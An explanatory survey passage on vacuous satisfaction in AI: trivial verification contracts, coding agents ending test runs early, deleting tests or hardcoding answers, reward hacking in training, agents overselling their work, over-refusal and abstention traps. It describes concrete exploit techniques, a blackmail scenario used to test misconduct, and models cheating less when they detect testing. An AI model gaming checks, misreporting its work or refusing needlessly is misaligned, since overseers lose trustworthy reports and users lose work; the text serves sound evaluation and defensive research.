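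Fully trivial contracts seem fairly rare when a model has to write the contract. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 programs with contracts that language models had written and Verus had accepted. For each contract, they used Verus to try to prove that the precondition was always false or the postcondition always true. The proof succeeded for 104 contracts (1.5%), nearly all of which had a postcondition that was always true.

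The rate depended heavily on the workflow. Wang and colleagues compared two that used GPT-4o, AutoVerus and StarVerus. AutoVerus had more programs accepted (77.0% against 73.4%), but about 13% of its contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. A developer choosing by acceptance rate alone would have picked the workflow that wrote more empty contracts.

A model can also omit the postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, using a method Yue Li and colleagues published in 2025. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the specification.

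These figures don't show that the model was cheating, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either and the model may just have copied its form. The programs were also mostly right, since 92.6% of them passed the benchmark's basic tests. But Dafny had proved only properties such as termination, so the word "verified" gave little reason to believe that the programs solved the problem. Vempaty and colleagues also point out that a postcondition that doesn't refer to a separate specification isn't necessarily empty.

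### Filters for empty contracts

The simplest filter rejects any program unless at least one of its postconditions refers to a condition the specification defines. Vempaty and colleagues built one that takes less than a hundredth of a second per component. If the filter instead required every postcondition to refer to such a condition, a program with no postconditions would pass vacuously.

In an audit of their own system before launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this filter. After they made the filter compulsory, 11.5% of the fully verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Errors in translation, errors in the tests, or weak specifications could explain some of these failures. In their example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result that isn't negative,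 so a program that always returns 0 passes both the verifier and the filter.

A designer can catch weak specifications by testing the contract itself against examples, including wrong outputs that it should reject. Wang and colleagues ran such tests on the accepted programs, and 23.6% failed. Their tests also required the precondition to accept the input paired with each wrong output. Without this requirement, a vacuous contract could pass by refusing all inputs.

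To measure how much the tests miss, Wang and colleagues took contracts that matched a trusted reference and altered them in a known direction. Examples of correct behaviour exposed 391 of the 394 contracts whose precondition had become too narrow. Wrong outputs exposed 334 of the 415 whose postcondition had become too weak, and most of the others escaped because the examples included no wrong output that the weakened postcondition newly allowed. The tests are therefore good at catching preconditions that are narrowing towards accepting no input, but somewhat less good at catching postconditions that are weakening towards allowing any output.

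Comparing the contract with a reference covers every input, but depends on the reference being right. Verus could prove the contract equivalent to the reference for only 63.2% of the programs that passed all available tests. Some of the rest may be correct, because a failed proof doesn't show that the two differ, and some references were themselves faulty. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and judged 36 to be probably defective. Of the contracts they had flagged as trivial, 17 matched a reference that was trivial in the same way.

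The verifier can also check the examples by proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), language models wrote contracts for 110 Dafny programs that came with tests. When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses only the method's contract. Suppose a test asserts that the largest number in 5, 3, 7 is 7. The test fails if the precondition is always false, because the call isn't allowed, or if the postcondition is always true, because the contract then says too little about the result to prove the assertion. The system also ran negative tests, which Dafny should reject, and prompted the model to try again whenever one passed.

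In the researchers' own comparison, 106 of the 110 contracts were logically equivalent to those written by experts. Li and colleagues' method had also included tests, but Dafny assumed they were true during verification and checked them only when the program ran. A contract with no postcondition could therefore pass verification under that method, but it would have failed if Dafny had been required to prove the tests.

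## Coding agents that end the test run or delete the tests

Developers rarely prove that their software is correct and usually test it instead. Each test runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are also the usual way to judge coding agents, which are language models that can write, edit and run code. A set of tests produces no failures if no test runs, so it can pass vacuously, like a contract with no postcondition.

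### How an empty test run counts as a pass

When a program ends, it returns a status code that indicates success or an error. A simple evaluator runs all the tests as one program and checks only this status code. But the agent's code runs inside that program, so it can end the program with a success code before any test has checked a result. The evaluator then counts the tests as passed because the run ended without reporting a failure.

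Deleting or disabling a failing test has a similar effect, since a test that doesn't run can't fail. The table compares two rules an evaluator might use on an invented task with ten tests.

| What the agent hands in | Tests run | Tests failed | Rule: no test failed | Rule: all ten ran and passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program | 10 | 0 | pass | pass |
| A program with a bug | 10 | 3 | fail | fail |
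| A program that ends the test run at once | 0 | 0 | pass | fail |
| The program with the bug, minus the three failing tests | 7 | 0 | pass | fail |
| A list of the ten expected answers | 10 | 0 | pass | pass |

The first rule accepts a program that does nothing, while the second rejects it as long as the count comes from a source the agent can't alter. This condition matters because code that can end the test run can often change the test report too. Neither rule catches the agent in the last row, which copied the expected answers into its program. This is hardcoding, which needs a different fix. It isn't vacuous, because all ten tests run and compare real values.

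Similar gaps are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks that test agents' command-line skills. Researchers told three leading models to pass each task's checks without solving the task, and the models could not see the checking code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. This figure measures how many evaluators have a gap, and is weak evidence of how often an agent would use one without being asked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sort the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and argue that benchmarks need to be secure by design.

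### Training four models on a leaky evaluator

An agent in training has a strong incentive to use such a gap. The Meta study *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. The models trained for 500 steps on 1,461 hard problems from programming competitions, and the researchers kept another 163 problems to measure the results.

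Each attempt earned 4 points for passing the evaluator and up to 1 point for formatting the answer properly. The evaluator ran the agent's code and the tests in the same process, so the code could end the test run and still pass. If a model can solve one in 50 of these problems, a well-formatted honest attempt earns 1.08 points on average, while a well-formatted attempt that ends the test run earns 5 points every time.

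This difference affects training even if the model rarely tries the exploit at first, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If 31 attempts fail and one scores higher by ending the test run, training makes only that one more likely.

Hu and colleagues made sure that the models knew what was possible, and they did this in two separate experiments. In the first, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every task) described three exploits:

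- ending the test run early with a signal of success
- returning an answer that counts as equal to any other value
- adding a settings file that turns failures into passes in the test report

In the second, the researchers trained the models on made-up documents about the testing environment, and the system prompt didn't mention exploits.

Hu and colleagues also ran every submission through a strict evaluator to see what the models had learned. Its results did not affect the reward. When the system prompt described the exploits, the share of submissions that passed the leaky evaluator rose during training, but almost none passed the strict one. Nearly all the passes on the leaky evaluator came from exploits, mainly early exit.

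The leaky pass rate also rose above the strict one in all four document-trained models. Gemma and Llama came to rely mainly on early exit, and Gemma's whole solution was usually a single command to stop. The larger Qwen model relied mainly on the settings file, while the smaller one started using early exit later and used it less often.

These results depend on the models knowing about the exploits beforehand. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, where reinforcement learning produced less exploitation than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry exploitation over from one problem to another. In their experiments with training on examples, GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. An evaluator with loopholes therefore rewards early exit, but whether a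 model finds that exploit and keeps using it also depends on the model.

### How the strict evaluator works

The strict evaluator treats a missing result as a failure. It loads the submission in a separate process, calls the required function directly on each test input, and waits for it to return a value. It then converts that value to text and compares the text with the expected answer.

A submission that ends its process early returns no result, which the strict evaluator counts as a failure, much like scoring a paused game as a loss. The answer that counts as equal to anything no longer helps, because the evaluator compares two pieces of text instead of using the answer's own equality check. The settings file has no effect because the evaluator doesn't load it.

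In the example above, switching to the strict evaluator would lower the reward for early exit from 5 points to 1, just below the 1.08 for an honest attempt. The gap is small because the model still fails 49 times out of 50, so it may not learn much unless it also trains on easier problems.

The strict evaluator uses the same test inputs as the leaky one, so a program with hardcoded answers still passes. The Qwen models in the document-trained experiment passed it on some problems, but Hu and colleagues found that they had mostly hardcoded the test cases. Passing the strict evaluator is therefore good evidence that a program returned the right answers for those inputs, but weaker evidence that it solves the problem.

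A submission can also fail the strict evaluator for reasons unrelated to cheating, so Hu and colleagues counted a submission as an exploit only if it passed the leaky evaluator, failed the strict one, and contained one of the three known exploits in its code. They checked 400 of these by hand, half of them early exits, and all were genuine exploits.

### Prohibitions and code review

Telling the model not to cheat is much easier than rebuilding the evaluator, but it didn't prevent the exploits in any of the four models Hu and colleagues tested. They tried five versions of the system prompt that described the exploits, ranging from a request to use them to a statement that they were undesirable and that only dangerously misaligned AIs would resort to them. The prohibitions delayed the exploits and modestly reduced them.

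A prohibition has so little effect here because the evaluator still gave 4 points to a submission that broke the rule, and nothing for obeying it. Each time a forbidden attempt scored higher than the honest ones alongside it, training made the model more likely to ignore the instruction. These prompts also described the exploits they forbade, so the experiment doesn't show how a prohibition would affect a model that had never been exposed to them.

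Code review can catch exploits that the tests miss. Hu and colleagues tested it in teams where the planning agent had learned to exploit the tests and another agent wrote the code. When the coding agent had to review and revise its own code, every model tested produced fewer exploits, but most still produced some. A separate reviewing agent blocked most exploits, but even the reviewers that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions.

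Most reviewers also accepted more exploits when they knew that the leaky evaluator had passed the submission. A developer who adds a reviewer because the tests are unreliable should probably not show the reviewer the test result.

Rejecting a cheat may not stop agents that have already seen it from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied one labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

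Early exit seems to spread less easily than some other exploits. Hu and colleagues showed untrained agents ten earlier submissions from one of the models that had learned to cheat, then gave them new problems to solve. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the settings-file exploit in 84.9% of its submissions, but early exit in only 18.6%. They suggest that a settings file looks like ordinary test equipment that a programmer might reuse, while a bare command to stop looks unrelated to the problem. GPT-5.5 never copied early exit on its first attempt, but copied it in 3.9% of cases where that attempt failed and it could try again.

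Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit will spread from agent to agent. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the agent before it, and a small fraction x of them are exploits. The chance of seeing one exploit is then about kx. If the agent copies it with probability θ, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability u, the fraction of exploits among its own passing submissions is about:

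(kθ/u) × x

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.08, the factor is 0.5 for an agent that solves 80% of problems, so the exploit becomes half as common at each step. For an agent that solves 20%, the factor is 2, and the exploit doubles at each step while it is still rare because there are too few honest solutions to crowd it out. This matches the experiments, where exploits mostly faded on the full set of problems but persisted in several chains of agents that worked only on hard ones.

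### Permitting the exploit during training

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave in a much wider range of ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it can result from reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks. They could largely prevent it with inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable.

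Jose and Stastny (2026) tested it again in *Shallow Beliefs*, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers, so the model could pass only by ending the test run before the checks or by hardcoding those answers. The system prompt hinted at both methods. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct five times in each condition. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

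They then looked for misconduct unrelated to tests. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also put the model through 101 other situations and scored its behaviour in eight ways. The overall score was the average of these ten results.

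As a control, Jose and Stastny trained the same model in a patched environment where neither exploit worked. Models that had learned to cheat scored higher for misconduct than the controls. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

A likely explanation is that the model has already learned to associate cheating with bad character from the text it was first trained on. If it learns to cheat without permission, training may also strengthen the rest of that character. If the prompt says the developers want it to cheat, the same behaviour counts as following instructions. If so, a prohibition that slows the exploit without preventing it could make matters worse, because the model would be learning to do what it was explicitly told not to do. Jose and Stastny didn't test prohibitions,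 so this is a guess.

Inoculation prompting does not stop the model from ending the test run, and Jose and Stastny note that the permission in the prompt can even make it learn to do so sooner. A developer who knows about a gap in the evaluator should close it. The prompt is useful for gaps that nobody has found yet, because it may limit the damage if the model finds them first.

The permission also has to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same message beforehand by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that described cheating on tests as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model trained without the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five.

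The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that a 2026 replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models tested. The two groups used some of the same tests for misconduct but different training environments. Jose and Stastny's own result comes from one model in one environment, so it can't settle whether the method fails in certain models or depends on details of the training. For now, a developer who uses the method should also train a version without the prompt and compare the two.

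### Hidden tests and missing test files

The usual remedy for hardcoding is to keep some tests hidden, because an agent that has copied the visible answers will fail on inputs it has never seen. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well this works. For each of 154 hard programming problems, an agent gets a folder with the problem, a template for its solution, some test cases and the script that runs them. It can edit or delete any of these files. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and run them after the agent has finished.

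Researchers used hidden tests to check the work of three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one was sometimes a genuine attempt that had missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code passed both sets of tests with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, because the hidden tests were too similar to the visible ones.

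Hidden tests alone also don't catch early exits. If the evaluator counts a run without failures as a pass, a program that ends the run will pass both the hidden and the visible tests. The strict evaluator in the Meta study caught early exits but let hardcoded answers through. An evaluator needs to require a result for every test and include some tests the agent hasn't seen.

Gabor and colleagues also had language models judge each solution. On problems with a clear right answer, these judges detected cheating and dubious shortcuts better than hidden tests did. GPT-5 caught every known case, though there were only 12, and raised one false alarm. But the judges were given only the problem and the final solution, so they couldn't detect a missing test file. The researchers checked for that by looking for changes to the files.

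This check showed that Gemini had deleted test files on about 3% of the clear problems, but its solution was correct in each of those cases. It had run the tests, passed them, and then deleted them, probably because it had been trained to clean up its own test files. Gabor and colleagues classed this as unwanted behaviour but not as cheating. An evaluator can tell the two apart by keeping a separate copy of the tests and running them at the end. If the solution passes, the deletion was careless but didn't hide a failure.

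### How often current models cheat

Benchmarks report very different rates of cheating, and much of the difference comes from whether an honest solution can pass the tests. In EvilGenie, the commercial agents each hardcoded answers on at most 2.1% of the 145 clear problems. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem, each agent hardcoded answers on two to four.

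*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports the same contrast in four newer models. The models cheated on at most 2% of problems on EvilGenie, but on 78% to 100% on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task so that no honest solution can pass. A model that rarely cheats on one benchmark may therefore still cheat often when the tests are wrong or the task is too hard.

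Roth and colleagues' own benchmark measures a third kind of cheating, looking up the answers. They added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software recorded whether the agent opened these files. They also varied how much the prompt said about the problem. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model opened at least one of the files.

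| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that a leak may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

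For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and a specific one brought it close to zero. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because designers usually don't know the specific weaknesses in advance. Specific prohibitions can also leave loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and considered whether it was still allowed to run the files.

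The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because the note that Roth and colleagues placed in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used the tests to match the expected behaviour exactly, then disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. This is very different from ending the test run and reporting success.

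These prohibitions worked better than the ones in the Meta study, but Roth and colleagues tested finished models, while Hu and colleagues kept rewarding theirs for breaking the rule.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to testing vacuous satisfaction because some of its tasks let an agent skip a verification step or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. Reward hacking rates across 13 leading models ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

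The newest models differ even more widely. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts both tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

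The tracker and a news report on its launch, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
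| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rates show that a model can complete a wide range of tasks with very little cheating, but some models may cheat less when they can tell they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they are a reason to look at agents in ordinary use as well.

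### Deleted tests in everyday work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examines about 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session against detailed criteria. One behaviour it looked for was overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

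In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests after a change to the program. The agent couldn't get one of the tests to work, so it deleted it. It then reported the tests as converted, with a tick beside the heading, and listed 16 converted tests from the same file. The remaining tests may well have all passed, as in the fourth row of the table of invented submissions.

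Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The often-quoted figure of about 2% applies to the public sessions; the rate across all sessions was closer to 1%. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of tasks. The same caution applies to comparing the two collections, which may differ in their users and projects as well as in how the agents behaved.

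These figures cover every kind of overselling, so deleted tests must be rarer still. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents, and 45 of its 3,607 reports (1.2%) involve tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, and people mostly post about sessions that went wrong, so 1.2% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The reports do show that users run into the problem outside experiments.

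A developer can't simply forbid agents to delete tests, because some should be deleted, such as those for a feature that has been removed. In Zhang's example, the agent was helping to remove a feature, although the user had wanted the test converted. A better safeguard is to compare the list of tests before and after the agent's work, outside the agent's control, and to require a person's approval for any test that has disappeared or no longer runs. The agent can then still propose removing a test, but it can't turn a failure into a pass by removing it.

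## Language models that are safe or accurate because they do not answer

A language model can avoid giving a bad answer by not answering, just as a coding agent can avoid failing a test by deleting it. The rules "never say anything harmful" and "never say anything false" only restrict what a model says, so a model that says nothing satisfies both.

Declining to answer, unlike deleting a test, is often the right choice. A model shouldn't explain how to make a nerve agent, and a model that doesn't know the safe dose of a drug should say so. The designer has to discourage models from declining needlessly while still letting them decline in cases like these.

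### Refusing harmless requests

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on people's judgments of which replies were more helpful and which were less harmful. The assistant often evaded sensitive questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In a second paper that year, they explained that raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Their next method, Constitutional AI, used judgments from a model that followed written principles. The resulting assistant still refused harmful requests but explained why.

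An invented example shows why raters can end up rewarding evasion. Someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and raters score three replies from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Harmlessness | Usefulness | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss the subject | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the mixtures to avoid | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Explains how to make a toxic gas on purpose | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

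The useful reply loses 0.05 on harmlessness because raters occasionally misjudge it. If training rewards harmlessness alone, that loss is enough to make refusing the highest-scoring choice. Multiplying the two scores gives both the refusal and the harmful reply a score of zero.

OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards the most helpful reply that stays within the safety rules, instead of training the model to either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tests it on two pairs of models. The models in one pair differ only in their safety training. The other pair is o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The results were similar in both pairs. Safe-completion training made the models more helpful and safer, so the other differences between the released models probably don't explain the improvement.

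Over-refusal is turning down a request that sounds harmful but isn't, such as how to kill a computer process. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) measures it on 913 such prompts. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, refused 1.33% of them, and the paper's own safety-focused model refused 1.86%. The test counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with something close to a stock refusal phrase, so it can miss replies that are merely vague. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses another language model to judge whether each refusal was unwarranted.

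A model can also get an over-refusal rate of zero just by complying with every request, so researchers report how often it refuses harmful requests as well. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports both measures for two earlier training methods. Models trained with SafeChain refused fewer harmless requests but had little protection against harmful ones. Models trained with R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too.

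Some over-refusal can be fixed without retraining. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a proper answer are still among its candidates for the next word. The paper's method raises or lowers the probability of refusal words as the model writes. On average over five datasets, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

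### When silence earns the highest score

A rule against false statements is easier to analyse, because researchers can count right and wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −k, and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50% at k = 1, 75% at k = 3 and 90% at k = 9.

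Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. At k = 3, a model with a 60% chance of being right on every question loses an average of 0.6 points per answer, so its best policy is never to answer. Teaching it when to abstain can't help, because it is equally likely to be wrong on every question. A designer who wants answers from this model has to set k below 1.5 or make the model more accurate. But if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, k = 3 is the correct penalty and the designer shouldn't use the model for this task.

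Most models are more accurate on some subjects than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which also averages 60%.

| What the model does | Average score at k = 1 | Average score at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Answers only the easier half | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 |

At k = 3, answering nothing scores higher than answering everything but lower than answering selectively. A model that starts out answering everything can therefore raise its score by abstaining more often, but it may not stop at the point where its score is highest.

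Many models start from a point where they would score higher by never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a 2025 benchmark with k = 1, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero, the score a model would get for never answering.

### Training with a fixed reward for abstaining

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. The table compares four treatments, including their own method, KARL. The last column shows the score at k = 1, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

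| Model and treatment | Right | No answer | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, +1 for right answers, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| Llama, +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
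| Qwen, +1 for right answers, otherwise 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, +1 right, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

Penalising wrong answers made both models much less likely to give one, but they also gave fewer right answers. Llama abstained more than its reward justified, since it scored higher with KARL under the same rule. Qwen, by contrast, left 83% of the questions unanswered and still scored higher than it did with KARL, because it could answer fewer of them correctly than Llama could. A designer who wants Qwen to answer more often needs a smaller penalty for wrong answers, since better training on the same reward could leave just as many questions unanswered.

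With small training batches, the penalty drove a model to abstain on every question. All its attempts then scored the same, so it had nothing more to learn from. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

The trap comes partly from how the training method compares attempts at the same question, as in the coding experiments. A common version takes the difference between each attempt's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose that, in eight attempts at a hard question, seven wrong answers score 0 and one refusal gets a small positive reward. After the division, the refusal's lead over the average is about 2.6 however small the reward is, so when no attempt is right, a reward of 0.05 for refusing has the same effect as a reward of 1.

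In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. The agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions and getting none right, which earned it about 0.05 per question. An agent trained without the refusal reward got 49.3% right and would have earned about ten times as much under the same rewards, so the first agent was stuck in a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because refusing is much easier to learn than a search with several steps.

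The result changed when the agent first learned from 5,000 example searches by a stronger model. With a refusal reward of 0.2, it got 48.8% of questions right, refused 23.9% and got 27.3% wrong. Even with a refusal reward of 0.8, it refused only 44.1% and earned about 0.78 per test question, slightly less than the 0.80 it could have earned by refusing everything. The agent's initial skill therefore seems to have influenced how often it refused more than which policy scored highest did.

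*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for abstaining directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this works reliably only once a model has some skill at the task.

### Rewarding abstention only where it is useful

KARL, the method in the table, bases the reward for abstaining on the model's sampled attempts at the same question. An abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one attempt is right, and +1 if none is. A single lucky guess makes a question count as answerable, so the method can penalise abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong.

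Training also begins with a stage that rewards only right answers on half the questions. On those questions, abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, so a group of responses that contains only these can't train the model to abstain. When Gao and colleagues used this reward for all the questions in the first stage, Llama completely stopped abstaining and never relearned to, because the second stage could not reward abstentions that the model no longer produced.

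The more often an earlier version of the agent answered a question correctly, the less Zhang and colleagues reward the agent for refusing it. They also lower the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch, which works like a flexible minimum answer rate.

| Search agent | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained in search, no refusal reward | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
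| Untrained in search, adjusted reward | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% |
| Started from examples, no refusal reward | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Started from examples, adjusted reward | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The agent that started from examples gave fewer right answers, by 2.3 percentage points, and fewer wrong answers, by 15.7 points. These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so an agent trained this way may refuse more questions about them.

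A fixed minimum answer rate would stop a model from refusing every question, but it can also force bad answers. In the invented example with k = 3, the best policy is to answer the easier half of the questions. Requiring answers to 80% of them lowers the average score from 0.3 to −0.24, which is worse than answering none.

### How a model can stop giving answers it knows

Che and colleagues found that a penalty for wrong answers can make a model refuse to answer even questions whose answers it knows well. They trained a small Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. The model had to choose between answering and refusing at the start of each reply.

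Che and colleagues tracked 500 easy questions that were not part of the training. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1 to below 0.01, but when forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The model had stopped answering because of the hard questions. When the researchers removed the effect of those questions' rewards, the median probability on the easy ones stayed at 1.

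Their explanation is that the model's decision whether to answer is partly shared across questions, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it rarely receives the rewards that would reinforce answering.

As a safeguard, designers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Here the penalty fails at the same time as the reward, because the effect of each on the choice to answer is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model answers. This factor falls from 0.25 when q is one half to about 0.0001 when q is one in 10,000, so the pull back towards answering becomes about 2,500 times weaker. In a single run, a larger model stayed silent for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering.

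Answering every question earned a negative average score, so the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. A designer who watches only the average reward would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues propose to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns:

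αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

After training, the designer withholds any answer whose confidence is below k/(1 + k). The first term, a reward for being right, is essential because without it a model could always answer wrongly, report a confidence of 0 and get the full score of 1. A model that was right 30% of the time and reported 30% confidence would score only 0.79. When the first term has a weight of α = 2, as in the experiments, the model that is right 30% of the time scores 1.39, while the one that is always wrong still scores 1. Any α above 1 ensures that a model always raises its score by becoming more accurate.

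With this reward, the small model's confidence was high enough to answer 78% to 81% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model's confidence was high enough to answer 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether the method also works when a model states its confidence in words.

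### Charges for length and tool calls

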